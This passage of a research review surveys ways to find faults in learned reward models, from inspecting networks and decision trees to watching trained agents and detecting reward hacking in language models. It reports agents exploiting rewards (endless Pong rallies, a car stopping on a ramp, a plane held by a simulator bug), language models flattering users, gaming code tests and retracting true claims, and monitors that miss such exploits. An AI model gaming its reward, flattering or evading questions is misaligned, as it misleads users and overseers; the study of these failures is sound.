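- **Irrelevant measurements.** The true reward for the jointed arm depends only on the distance to the target and the effort of moving. Removing other measurements, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the arm's behaviour, and each one left in made it worse. Removing them didn't help with feeding, because the measurement that misled that network is part of the true reward.
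- **Mistakes in the labels.** Simulated raters who erred as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts mislabelled less than 3% of pairs, but agents did much worse. Accuracy was again a poor guide: networks that reached 99.5% on held-back comparisons led to worse behaviour than some that reached 98.5% after training on less data.
- **Missing information.** When the feeding reward received no measurements of the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled its contents, and it succeeded in 4% of attempts. With those measurements, the success rate in this comparison was 97%. A robot that trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of attempts even though it couldn't observe the food itself.

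The scratching reward failed even with accurate labels, all the relevant measurements and no irrelevant ones. It improved sharply when the researchers added a measurement of whether the robot had just scratched successfully. The network could have computed this from the measurements it already had, but it did not learn to. Threshold trees also depend on well-chosen measurements.

Tien and colleagues used gradient saliency to explain the failures, and also mapped how much each measurement varied. Variation matters because a measurement with a small slope can still have a large effect on the reward if it varies widely. Suppose a reward falls by 1 per unit of distance from the target and rises by 0.05 per unit of joint speed. The slope for distance is 20 times as large. But if the distance can change by only 0.4 and spinning adds 50 units of speed, the agent can gain 2.5 from speed and at most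 0.4 from distance.

Their maps came from recordings of agents that had already trained on the faulty rewards, so they explain failures after training rather than show how to inspect a reward model beforehand. Nobody would have known before training how fast the arm would spin, but a developer could still have scored made-up states, such as the arm spinning at ten times its usual speed or a spoon behind the patient's head. Either test could have exposed the fault in seconds, but only if someone had thought to try it.

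### Measuring the distance from the true reward

Another approach is to replace the human reader with a number. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, which compares two rewards without training an agent on either. It first converts each reward to a standard form that cancels any potential-based shaping. For a step from state s to state t by action a, the standard form is

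R(s, a, t) + average of [γR(t, A, T) − R(s, A, T) − γR(S, A, T)]

The capitals A, S and T stand for actions and states drawn at random from distributions that the tester chooses. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of steps:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale or shaping, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much return an agent can lose by training on one reward instead of the other. The limit is tighter when the sample resembles what the best agents would encounter.

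"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" tested EPIC in a maze where the agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. One reward was learned from preferences and another from an expert's demonstrations. A third, called Mirage, was designed to defeat EPIC. It matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way place, where it is higher than at the goal. The table shows each reward's distance from the true one for three samples of steps, and the true return of agents trained on it. Agents trained on the true reward had a return of −5.19.

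| Reward | Random agent's steps | Expert's steps | Mixture of both | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| From demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | Below 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looked better than the sound reward on the random agent's steps, because that agent rarely got near the place where Mirage was wrong. The mixture of expert and random actions exposed the fault, because the expert's actions took the agent around the wall and the random ones took it off the direct path. Gleave and colleagues conclude that any test that only queries a reward, including training an agent on it, can detect faults only in situations that the test reaches.

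Tien and colleagues found the same dependence with the feeding robot. A network trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward than one trained on perfect labels in the situations used to train the reward (0.136 against 0.165), but farther from it in the situations that agents later visited (0.164 against 0.130).

EPIC is mainly useful for research, because a developer who has only preferences has no true reward to measure the distance from. Gleave and colleagues suggest training several reward models in different ways and putting more trust in a large group that agree. But models trained on the same recordings can share a fault, which EPIC would show as agreement.

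EPIC would also fail to detect the survival bonus in the shooting game. Adding b to every reward adds b to the first term of the standard form and γb − b − γb = −b to the average, so the bonus cancels. If the sample contains only steps from live play, the distance between a reward with b = 0 and one with b = 0.05 is zero, even though an agent trained on the second learns to hide.

Later work found other weaknesses in EPIC and similar distances. EPIC pairs states at random as if one could follow the other, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be inaccurate on these pairs because they are so unlike its training data. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of this type is sound, meaning that a small distance does not guarantee that the possible loss is small relative to the full range of returns. *Reward Distance Comparisons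 Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses cases where the tester can sample only a few of the possible steps.

### Rewriting the reward in a simpler form

A developer without the true reward can still try to make the learned one easier to interpret. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) search for a simpler reward with the same optimal policies. They train a second network to assign a potential to each state, so that adding the shaping reward computed from these potentials makes the rewards as sparse or as smooth as possible. The method needs only the original network's outputs, so it works with any kind of reward model.

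For example, suppose an agent in a corridor of four squares earns 1 for each step it stays on the last square. A shaped version of this reward also gives 1 for every step towards that square and subtracts 1 for every step back. Ignoring the discount, the absolute values of the rewards for the six moves between squares and the one staying move add up to 7. The search for a sparse reward reduces this total to 1 by removing everything except the reward for staying, which lets a reader see what the task is.

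The method worked well on hand-written rewards that Jenner and Gleave disguised with shaping. In a 10-by-10 grid world, it recovered something close to the original reward even after they added random potentials. It worked much less well on learned rewards. Rewards learned from preferences still looked very noisy, although the goal was usually somewhat easier to see, and rewards learned from demonstrations differed even more from the true reward. In a task where a car must climb a hill, the simplified rewards were clearer than the originals but still noisy.

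Jenner and Gleave think the noise left in the learned rewards probably reflects real errors, because the same procedure removed the shaping from true rewards. Noise that remains after simplification might therefore be a warning sign, but it doesn't show which errors would affect the agent. They also warn that shaping can make a reward easier or harder to learn from, so an agent may behave differently under the original and simplified versions.

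A reward model can also look correct on inspection and still be flawed. The grid-world network that rewarded the absence of a goal gave nearly correct rewards in ordinary play, so a plot of those rewards would look right with or without simplification.

### Copying the network into a tree

A more direct way to get a readable reward is to fit a decision tree to the trained network, as Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos did in *Explaining Reward Functions in Markov Decision Processes* (2019). According to Michaud and colleagues, the method ranks the inputs by their importance across all states and by their importance in individual states. If the rankings largely agree, Russell and Santos treat them as a trustworthy explanation.

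Michaud and colleagues object that the original reward may contain faults that the simplified model leaves out. Jenner and Gleave add that a fitted copy usually isn't equivalent to the original, whereas their own method changes only the shaping. Agreement between the two rankings doesn't rule out a fault in the original reward, because both rankings come from simplified models that could omit the same fault.

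Even a tree that copies the network very closely can mislead. In the shooting game, suppose the network gives 0.05 for a quiet step and 1.05 for a score, and the tree gives 0 and 1. The tree is never off by more than 0.05 and ranks every step correctly. But an agent trained on the network's reward hides, while one trained on the tree's plays actively.

One advantage of copying the network into a tree, rather than learning a tree from preferences, is that the network can label as many situations as the developer likes, including invented ones. The tree's training data could therefore include spoons behind the patient's head. The developer could then compare the tree with the network on new inputs and, if they matched poorly, train agents on the tree itself. That would avoid the problem of a misleading copy, but the agents might perform worse.

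### Showing what the agent could have done instead

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) presents a method that automates part of the search for revealing comparisons. The method takes a short stretch of an agent's behaviour, constructs an alternative that starts from the same state, and shows the average reward for each. If a car receives 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, a reader might guess that the reward discourages swerving.

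A search algorithm looks for short, plausible alternatives that are similar to the original but have a very different reward. It also favours starting points where the agent strongly prefers some actions over others, and comparisons unlike those it has already shown.

The researchers tested the method on one learned reward, in a grid world where an agent rescues people from a burning building. In place of a human reader, they trained a second neural network on 800 comparisons, described by 46 hand-made features, and had it predict the average reward for new stretches of behaviour. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the real rewards. It predicted much better when trained on comparisons from the search algorithms than on randomly generated ones. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person would notice a fault.

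The method also needs a policy trained on the reward, both to supply the original behaviour and to guide the search. It therefore does not quite count as inspection before training, unless the learning method produces a policy along with the reward, as theirs did.

Showing average rewards can also mislead readers about penalty-avoiding policies. In the shooting game with w = 1 and b = 0.05, active play earns an average of 0.15 per step and hiding earns 0.05. A reader would conclude that the reward favours active play, although hiding earns more over a whole episode.

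### Recent work on robot rewards

The 2025 survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes Jenner and Gleave's method as a way to make a reward readable, and presents watching the trained policy as an alternative. Some newer work on robots is aimed at improving the reward model's training data and testing its outputs, rather than explaining its internal workings.

*RoboReward* (2026) tests 22 vision-language models, which are networks trained on both images and text, as general-purpose rewards for robots. It also relabels recordings to create examples of failure, which successful demonstrations lack. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that the resulting models outperformed larger ones on short tasks, which suggests that examples of failure can matter more than network size.

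*CriticHack* (2026) tests visual rewards by training robots on them. In one set of six control runs, the reward was the output of a network that estimates the probability of success. The network's training data included attempts by robots that had trained on other learned rewards. The success rate rose by an average of 15.8 percentage points, and the robots did not handle the wrong object more often. Examples from robots that exploit a reward may help a network recognise such behaviour, but a developer has to train some robots to collect those examples.

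### False alarms and misses in networks and trees

Reading a tree, like testing a network, can reveal a real fault that turns out not to harm the agent. The Chase tree's faults did its agent no harm, and the grid-world network followed the wrong rule but still produced a good policy. In both cases, nobody could tell from the reward alone whether the fault would affect the agent.

Trees have a clearer advantage when a reward is wrong where nobody thinks to check. A small threshold tree assigns every state to a visible leaf, so anyone reading the tree could see a large reward in a remote corner of a maze. In a network, a tester would find that reward only by scoring an input from that corner. Kalra and Brown's Atari trees lose much of this advantage because a synthetic trace can show only the states that the researcher collected.

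Trees have even less of an advantage over networks when the fault is an omission, such as the missing rule about speed in the first LunarLander tree. With either kind of model, someone has to think of speed unprompted, and can then check whether the model accounts for it by scoring a slow landing and a fast one. Every test of this kind that works on a network also works on a tree, so the benefit of trees is whatever a person learns from reading the rules in addition to testing.

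None of these studies measured how often either approach misses a fault or raises a false alarm. The tasks in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* could supply faulty reward models for such a test. In one task, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. If the recordings show the agent stopping only at the goal, a reward model may learn to reward calm water, which the agent can get by stopping anywhere. The benchmark is meant for testing ways to prevent this confusion, but researchers could also train trees and networks on the same recordings and count how many of the faults people find in each.

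## Finding the fault by watching the trained agent

A developer who can't interpret a reward model can train an agent on it and check the agent's behaviour for signs of a fault. This works with any kind of reward model, and the developer doesn't have to guess where the fault is, because training searches for high-scoring behaviour. For instance, the jointed arm spun after training, so nobody had to think of testing how its reward scored spinning. But the method takes at least one training run, and it reveals only faults that affect what the agent does.

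### Early cases in Atari games

Christiano and colleagues found the endless Pong volleys while testing versions of their method with parts removed. The version that produced the volleys left out the feedback during training. A program that looked up the game's score supplied the comparisons. The researchers could see the problem because they had both the true score and videos.

The score alone would have been weak evidence of the fault. An agent that loses every point has a return of −21, one that wins every point has 21, and one that rallies forever has 0. On a graph, the endless rally looks like an agent that has learned half the game and stalled, but the problem is obvious on video.

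Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) report a second set of cases in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine games using recordings of an expert player and comparisons of 25-step clips, with new comparisons added throughout training. To check the finished reward models, they froze the one from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps.

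Agents trained on a frozen reward model never did significantly better than agents trained on one still being updated, although a finished model should make a game easier to learn. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. Graphs for these games show the learned return rising while the game score collapses, and videos show the agents exploiting loopholes. Ibarz and colleagues link such loopholes to the timing of the learned reward, which can match the score well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25. In some games an agent can exploit rewards that come at slightly the wrong moment.

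Raters who keep giving feedback can close such loopholes, but only after a delay. The human raters in this study labelled clips about every six hours, and the agent took about 1.2 million steps between sessions. Even with continuing feedback, the score sometimes dropped temporarily as the learned reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes.

Ibarz and colleagues report that reward hacking persisted only when they froze the feedback. But in Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploring dangerous rooms, the agent became passive even though feedback continued. The human raters had marked down clips in which the player died, although the game's score doesn't penalise deaths. More comparisons from raters with the same habit would probably have strengthened this penalty. The penalty explains only part of the poor result, because the raters also got about 5% to 10% of comparisons wrong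 in these experiments, and such errors are unusually harmful in this game.

### Why a passive agent is hard to notice

A widening gap between the learned and true rewards is a clear warning, but a developer can see it only with access to the true reward. The learned return alone can look normal. In the shooting game with w = 1 and b = 0.05, an agent that switches from active play to hiding raises its learned return from 15 to 50. The graph of learned return climbs and then levels off, as it would for an agent that had mastered the game.

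An agent stuck in a passive habit under a sound reward also produces a flat return graph, but at a lower value. To notice the problem, the developer has to know how high the return should be. In Seaquest, Ibarz and colleagues' agents never learned to surface their submarine, and those trained on a learned reward scored about 500. Agents that used the same learning algorithm with the game's own score reached 12,400. A developer who didn't know the second score might think 500 was reasonable.

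The scale of a learned reward makes the graph even harder to read. Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero. Ibarz and colleagues did the same every 100,000 steps and also set their spread to a fixed value. Returns from early and late in training may therefore be on different scales.

Video helps, but the length of the clip matters. A ship that sits still for two seconds could be waiting for an enemy, and only a longer recording shows that it never fires. A developer could also count events such as shots fired or rooms entered. Counting takes little effort and doesn't require the true reward, but someone has to decide which events count as doing the task.

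### Sudden changes as agents become more capable

The same faulty reward can be harmless with a weak agent and harmful with a strong one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with nine faulty rewards in four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during the COVID pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They compared each faulty reward with a true reward, and wrote both by hand. For each faulty reward, they trained policy networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

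Larger networks usually earned more of the faulty reward. With five of the nine faulty rewards, they also earned less of the true one:

| Task | Fault in the reward | Sudden change in behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes is too small | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes |
| COVID | Political cost is missing | Yes |
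| Insulin | Health risk replaces total cost to the patient | No |

The second traffic reward led to a passive policy. A self-driving car has to merge from a ramp onto a highway full of simulated human drivers. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size learned to stop the car on the ramp. This let the highway traffic move faster and raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commuting time because the car on the ramp stayed stopped.

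One Riverraid reward encouraged the plane to survive as long as possible and shoot as little as possible. Most of the capable agents still did well by the game's own score, since they earned points for passing checkpoints. But some found a bug in the simulator that held the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting or moving.

Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between the faulty and true rewards over 30 episodes, early in training and again when the faulty reward peaked. The correlation was lower for the trained agents but in most cases still strongly positive, even where the agents exploited the fault. Checking that a reward tracks the true one on a weak agent's behaviour therefore gives little assurance about a strong agent.

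Pan and colleagues used hand-written rewards and built each fault into a short formula, by leaving out a term, changing its weight or measuring it in the wrong place. A learned reward can also be wrong in situations its training data never covered, so the rate of five in nine can't be used to estimate how often learned rewards fail. The network sizes at which behaviour changed don't carry over to learned rewards either.

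The basic mechanism carries over to learned rewards. The learning algorithm uses only the reward's numerical output, so a more capable agent can find a high-scoring behaviour whether the fault came from a person or a training process. The frozen Atari rewards show a similar pattern during training, as the game score falls while the agent gets better at earning the learned reward. Pan and colleagues also saw this in Riverraid, where further training on a different faulty reward first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

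### Comparing an agent with a trusted one

Because the change can come without warning, Pan and colleagues proposed a test for detecting it without the true reward. The detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable though not outstanding, and must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic.

Their detectors run the unknown policy and stop at regular intervals. At each stop, they compare the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in that situation. One of the two measures of difference they used is the Hellinger distance, defined as

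distance = ½ × sum over actions of (√p − √q)²

where p and q are the probabilities under the two policies. Suppose the trusted player in the shooting game fires on half its steps and the unknown one never fires. The distance is ½ × [(0.71 − 0)² + (0.71 − 1)²], or about 0.29. The detector then combines the distances into a single anomaly score, using either their average or their range (the largest minus the smallest). If the difference is the same at every step, the average is 0.29 but the range is 0, so a detector based on the range would miss this passive player.

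The table gives the AUROC of three detectors. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy as more anomalous than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the other measure of difference.

| Task and fault | Policies (problematic) | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
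|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed counted in one place | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed replaces commuting time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost missing | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector falls below 60% on at least one task. Both averages do little better than chance on the merge task where large networks stop the car. The samples are also small. Seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones give only 21 pairs to rank, so the ranking of one pair can change the AUROC by almost five points.

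Pan and colleagues also report the F-1 score, which combines the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. They chose the threshold that gave the highest score. On the first task all three detectors reach 0.824, the same score as flagging all ten policies.

This method doesn't depend on where the reward came from, so a developer could use it with a learned reward. One weakness is that a policy can differ from the trusted one because it is better, and the distance doesn't distinguish improvement from exploitation. Another is that a trusted policy may be hard to get. Pan and colleagues used small and medium-sized networks as the trusted policy because these rarely exploited their rewards, but in the shooting game a weak player is the most likely to hide, so a developer would have to confirm that the trusted agent does the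 task at all.

### Recent measurements during training

The most detailed recent measurements concern language models, whose answers take the place of actions. Few of these studies use a reward learned from preferences. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is one that does. It covers answers that flatter the user, needlessly long answers, and code that passes tests without solving the problem.

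Their detector is a small neural network that takes the reward model's activations as input, specifically the numbers from the second-to-last layer that are used to compute the final score. They trained it to separate answers that people preferred from exploitative answers written by a language model trained to earn high scores. Nobody has to interpret the activations, but the developer needs access to them.

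They then compared 500 genuine answers with 500 exploitative ones, all with rewards above 0.85:

| Average score from | Genuine answers | Exploitative answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Detector | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The reward model's two averages are close partly because the researchers selected only high-scoring answers. But those are the answers training encourages, and their scores barely indicate which are genuine.

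The detector had an average AUROC of 0.82 over the three kinds of exploit. Beigi and colleagues report that it misclassified between 4% and 9% of answers of each type. Error rates that low would require an AUROC of at least 0.85, so the two results can't describe the same set of answers. The detector did worse on exploits it hadn't been trained on. Detectors trained on flattery and tested on length, or the reverse, reached 0.75 to 0.77, but transfer to or from code gave only 0.55 to 0.62.

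Even a detector with low error rates would give mostly false alarms early in training, when exploitation is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are exploitative, and the detector misclassifies 5% of the exploitative answers and 5% of the genuine ones. It would flag 95 exploitative answers and 495 genuine ones, so about five in six alarms would be false. A rise in the number of alarms would be more informative than any single alarm.

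How much warning a developer gets also depends on the exploit. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, the true and learned measures of flattery rose together for a long time before separating, while code performance collapsed early and abruptly.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a general-purpose language model grades each answer against written criteria, so the reward is not learned from comparisons. The researchers add a bonus of 0.5 for a chosen bad habit, such as self-praise, and use the grade without the bonus as the reference for quality. They date the start of exploitation to the first training step at which the gap between the rewards with and without the bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the habit both pass set thresholds.

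They tried four habits on each of two datasets. Exploitation appeared in six of the eight settings, between steps 68 and 478. It appeared latest where answers with the habit tended to be worse in the first 60 steps, so training for quality initially discouraged the habit. With one dataset of medical questions, a model trained with the self-praise bonus later scored 36.1 on a health test, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without any bonus.

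Wang and colleagues then tested whether automatic detectors could tell from training logs when the exploitation began, without seeing the bonus. Their best detector, a language model that compares answers from different stages of training, was off by a total of 120 steps over the six runs, 82 of them in one run where the habit spread slowly. Two monitors that judged each step separately missed three of the six runs. An answer with some self-praise can look normal on its own. All six runs contained exploitation, so these errors don't measure false alarms.

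EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports false alarms in a setup where fixed programs check computer code. Each problem has an exploitable checker, which supplies the reward, and a secure one, and the difference between their scores measures exploitation. In one run with a Qwen 3 model, this gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent exploits were honest attempts whose mistakes weak tests had missed. Someone still has to read the answers to find out why the two scores differ.

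A developer may be able to estimate in advance how long a run will stay free of exploitation. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied coding tasks, where the training environment scores the answers, and found that the onset of exploitation varies considerably, even between repeated runs of the same training recipe. Its simulator learns from a handful of smaller runs and predicts the median onset for a new recipe with a relative error of 11.3%. The developer can make this estimate without a full run, but must already be able to recognise the exploitation in the smaller runs.

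### Cost, delay and blind spots

This method takes far more compute than scoring invented situations because it requires training an agent, and training agents of several sizes to look for sudden changes multiplies the compute needed. Examining the trained agent takes comparatively little. Pan and colleagues' detectors needed only 5 episodes per policy in the traffic task and 32 in the COVID task.

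Watching a trained agent takes more effort than inspection, but it shows which faults matter and which are harmless, like those in the Chase tree. Inspection can produce long lists of suspected faults. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) checked a large collection of training tasks with fixed, programmed rewards and found at least one quality issue in more than 60% of them without running any. They acknowledge that their check misses some issues and wrongly flags others, and it doesn't determine which issues an agent would exploit.

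A bad result from a trained agent also doesn't show what caused it. The reward model may fit poorly, or the agent may fail to earn the learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues list two more possible causes when people supply the comparisons: the raters may make mistakes, or they may want something different from the true score. The researchers could separate these causes by plotting learned reward against game score and by repeating the experiments with simulated raters. A developer without a true score would have to test the reward model itself, so watching the agent often leads to inspecting the model anyway.

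This method misses silent misalignment because an agent's training depends on the reward model only through the scores it gives to the situations the agent visits. If a faulty reward and a sound one give the same scores in all those situations, they produce the same policies, and every graph, video and comparison with a trusted agent will look the same. The CartPole fault, for example, affected the agents' behaviour only when the cart started at the edge of its track.

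A trusted policy may not help after such a change. If it also trained from the middle of the track, it may perform just as badly at the edge, and the distance between two policies that fail in the same way will be small.

Training a larger agent, or training for longer, can also expose a fault that nobody suspects, even if the task stays the same. In Pan and colleagues' traffic experiments, small networks let cars merge normally, but larger networks trained on the same reward stopped them. There is no obvious point at which to stop training, however. All eight of Wang and colleagues' settings rewarded a known bad habit. In two of them the model never exploited it, which the researchers think might have taken many more steps, and in two others exploitation began after step 450, so a developer who ended training at step 400 would have missed half of the faults.

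## Reward models for language models

When developers train a chatbot on a learned reward, the chatbot is the policy and each answer is usually a whole episode. The reward model, also a language model, gives each answer exactly one score, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. This means the survival bonus from the shooting game has no direct counterpart. But the balance between rewards and penalties can still be wrong, and a chatbot may then score best by not really answering.

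### When an evasive answer scores best

Suppose a reward model gives 1 for a correct answer, −c for a wrong one and e for an answer that avoids the question. A chatbot that would be right with probability p earns more by answering only if

p − (1 − p)c > e

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer incurs a penalty c, and the model answers correctly with probability p = 0.8. An evasive reply that earns e = 0.3 then scores higher on average than answering once c exceeds 2.5. A flat refusal, which earns 0, scores higher once c exceeds 4. As with hiding in the fixed-length shooting game, evasion is a fault only if the reward model penalises wrong answers more than their harm warrants or rewards saying little too highly.

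In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found that reward models overrate vague answers. They used a language model to rewrite answers to 100 questions, most of them about language-processing research, so that each answer made many general claims instead of a few specific ones. Three people then compared the vague and specific versions of each answer. Four reward models disagreed with the majority on an average of more than half of the pairs. The researchers suggest that raters penalised vague statements less in the training data because such statements are harder to prove wrong.

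Admitting doubt, by contrast, can lower an answer's score. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to factual and mathematical questions. Hedging the correct answer this way reduced the accuracy of five reward models by an average of 22.6%. All five also tended to score a confident wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. A chatbot trained on such rewards could learn to be vague without learning to say that it is unsure.

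Refusals depend mainly on how much weight the reward gives to helpfulness relative to avoiding harm. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward whose helpfulness weight they could adjust separately, and trained three language models at several settings. Raising the weight made the answers more helpful and more harmful, and lowering it did the reverse. They used only prompts for which the more helpful of two recorded answers was also less safe, so the experiment doesn't show how often a low weight leads to refusals of harmless requests.

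### A model that withdraws true claims

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, published figures that show a form of penalty avoidance developing during training, although they don't describe it that way. They wanted to reduce false statements in long answers by Gemma 3 12B, a language model from Google. Their rewards come mainly from probes, which are small networks that read a language model's internal activations and estimate a probability. Training has four steps:

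1. The model writes a long answer to a factual question.
2. One probe marks the factual claims, and another flags those that are probably false.
3. In a separate conversation, the model chooses to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, and writes a short text to carry out its choice.
4. A further probe estimates whether the retraction or correction succeeds, and this estimate becomes the reward.

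A clearly written, specific correction earns between 0.1 and 0.95, and a retraction of the same quality earns between 0.065 and about 0.62. The published rules contain no positive reward for keeping a claim, even though some flagged claims are true and keeping them is the right choice. The table follows the model through training, and each figure is an average over three random seeds.

| Training step | Flagged false claims corrected | Flagged false claims retracted | Flagged true claims left intact |
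|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% | 37% |
| 60 | 3% | 50% | 5% |
| 96 | 10% | 21% | 0.3% |
| 360 | 17% | 36% | 0% |

By step 60, the model was retracting claims far more often and correcting them slightly less often. Prasad and colleagues had expected retraction to be easier to learn, so they subtracted a penalty from its reward and increased the penalty whenever retractions exceeded 40% of the total. This probably explains why retractions later fell and corrections rose. The reward had no similar safeguard for true claims, and by the end the model almost never maintained one.

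The reward did little damage in this case because the probes wrongly flagged only one or two of the about 63 claims in an answer. Nearly nine in ten flags were correct, so deferring to a flag was usually sensible. The same reward would do more damage with a less accurate detector.

Prasad and colleagues report a 58% reduction in false claims when the probes keep running after training and the model picks the best of 32 attempts at each retraction or correction. Only 10 of those percentage points come from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Inserting the retractions and corrections as the model writes makes the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounts for another 35, and the retractions and corrections themselves account for the other 13. The researchers also checked whether the model had simply learned to claim less. It made 63.6 claims per answer before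 training, 63.4 after training without insertions, and 59.1 with them.

In about 3% of answers, the insertions caused a worse failure. When the model wrongly retracted a premise of the question near the start, it then refused to engage with the question or kept interrupting itself. Asked about the legal case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, it began with a sound correction but later wrote that it knew of no such case, then alternated between discussing the case and withdrawing what it had just written. Prasad and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training with insertions in place. The reward scored each retraction in a separate conversation, so it did not account for the retraction's effect on the rest of the answer.

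### What a reader can check in four designs

Someone who wants to find such faults before training can inspect more of some reward models than of others:

| Design | What a reader can check | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Single score from a network | The score of any answer the reader supplies | Everything between the answer and the score |
| Decision tree over quality scores | Which qualities decide a comparison, and in what order | How a network scores each quality |
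| Weighted internal features | Each feature's weight and the texts that activate it | How the network computes the features |
| Weighted rubric or written reasons | Each criterion and its weight, or the stated reasons | How a language model applies the criteria or reaches its verdict |

### Audits of single-score models

Most released reward models output a single score. Auditors test them by making inputs that differ in one respect and comparing the scores, much as Michaud and colleagues did with their grid-world network.

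Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features this way: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Their four reward models, built on Gemma and Llama language models, were all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preferences. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Jargon caused about as much disagreement as vagueness, while lists caused the least, at about 15%. The training data partly explain this, since raters had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers contained one.

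Fein and colleagues tested five models, including the leader of a public ranking. In one test, the user's message suggested an answer. They counted only questions on which the reward model scored the right answer highest when the user suggested nothing:

| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
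| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | Nearly 100% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

They also found that some developers had overcorrected for length. The old DeBERTa model favours long answers, but several newer models, whose developers had filtered their data to prevent this, sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. When they moved the correct answer to a different place in a list of options, accuracy varied by 2% to 28%, depending on the model.

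Some of these faults are easy to remove once someone has found them. Fein and colleagues average a network's final activations over hedged answers and over direct answers, and take the difference as a direction p of length 1. They then replace each activation h with

h − (p · h)p

which removes the part of h that lies along p. This reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models, and similar corrections reduced the length and position biases in most cases. Applying all three together lowered average accuracy on a general test only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method failed for agreement with the user, because it also made the models less likely to agree when the user was right.

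*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes a broader search that doesn't start from a suspected bias. The search scores every token (a word or part of a word) in a model's vocabulary as a complete answer to a prompt. The highest- and lowest-scoring tokens reveal different values in reward models built on Llama and on Gemma. These differences persisted when the researchers trained new reward models on the two bases and controlled for the data. The search covers every one-token answer, but it can't be extended to every possible paragraph.

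### A decision tree over five qualities

In January 2025, Min Li published a reward model that ends in a small decision tree. Li started from a Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters, built on Gemma 2, and retrained only its last layer. The network now predicts separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity instead of a single score. Its training data came from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers from 0 to 4 on each quality.

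The tree takes the differences between two answers' ratings and applies at most three yes-or-no tests. Each leaf gives the share of training pairs in which people preferred the first answer. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, this version scored 95.4, against 94.3 for the network it started from. A version with 8 billion parameters scored 94.5, against 93.1 for its starting network. Adding a readable last stage therefore did not reduce accuracy here. The network still produces the ratings that the tree uses, so these scores don't show how well a tree would do without one.

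Li also fitted trees to the choices of people and of language models, using people's ratings of the answers. The trees for people and for GPT-4o both test helpfulness first, then correctness, then coherence. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B tests verbosity first. A developer planning to use Llama-3.1-8B as a judge could see from its tree that the model puts too much weight on length, without training anything on its judgements.

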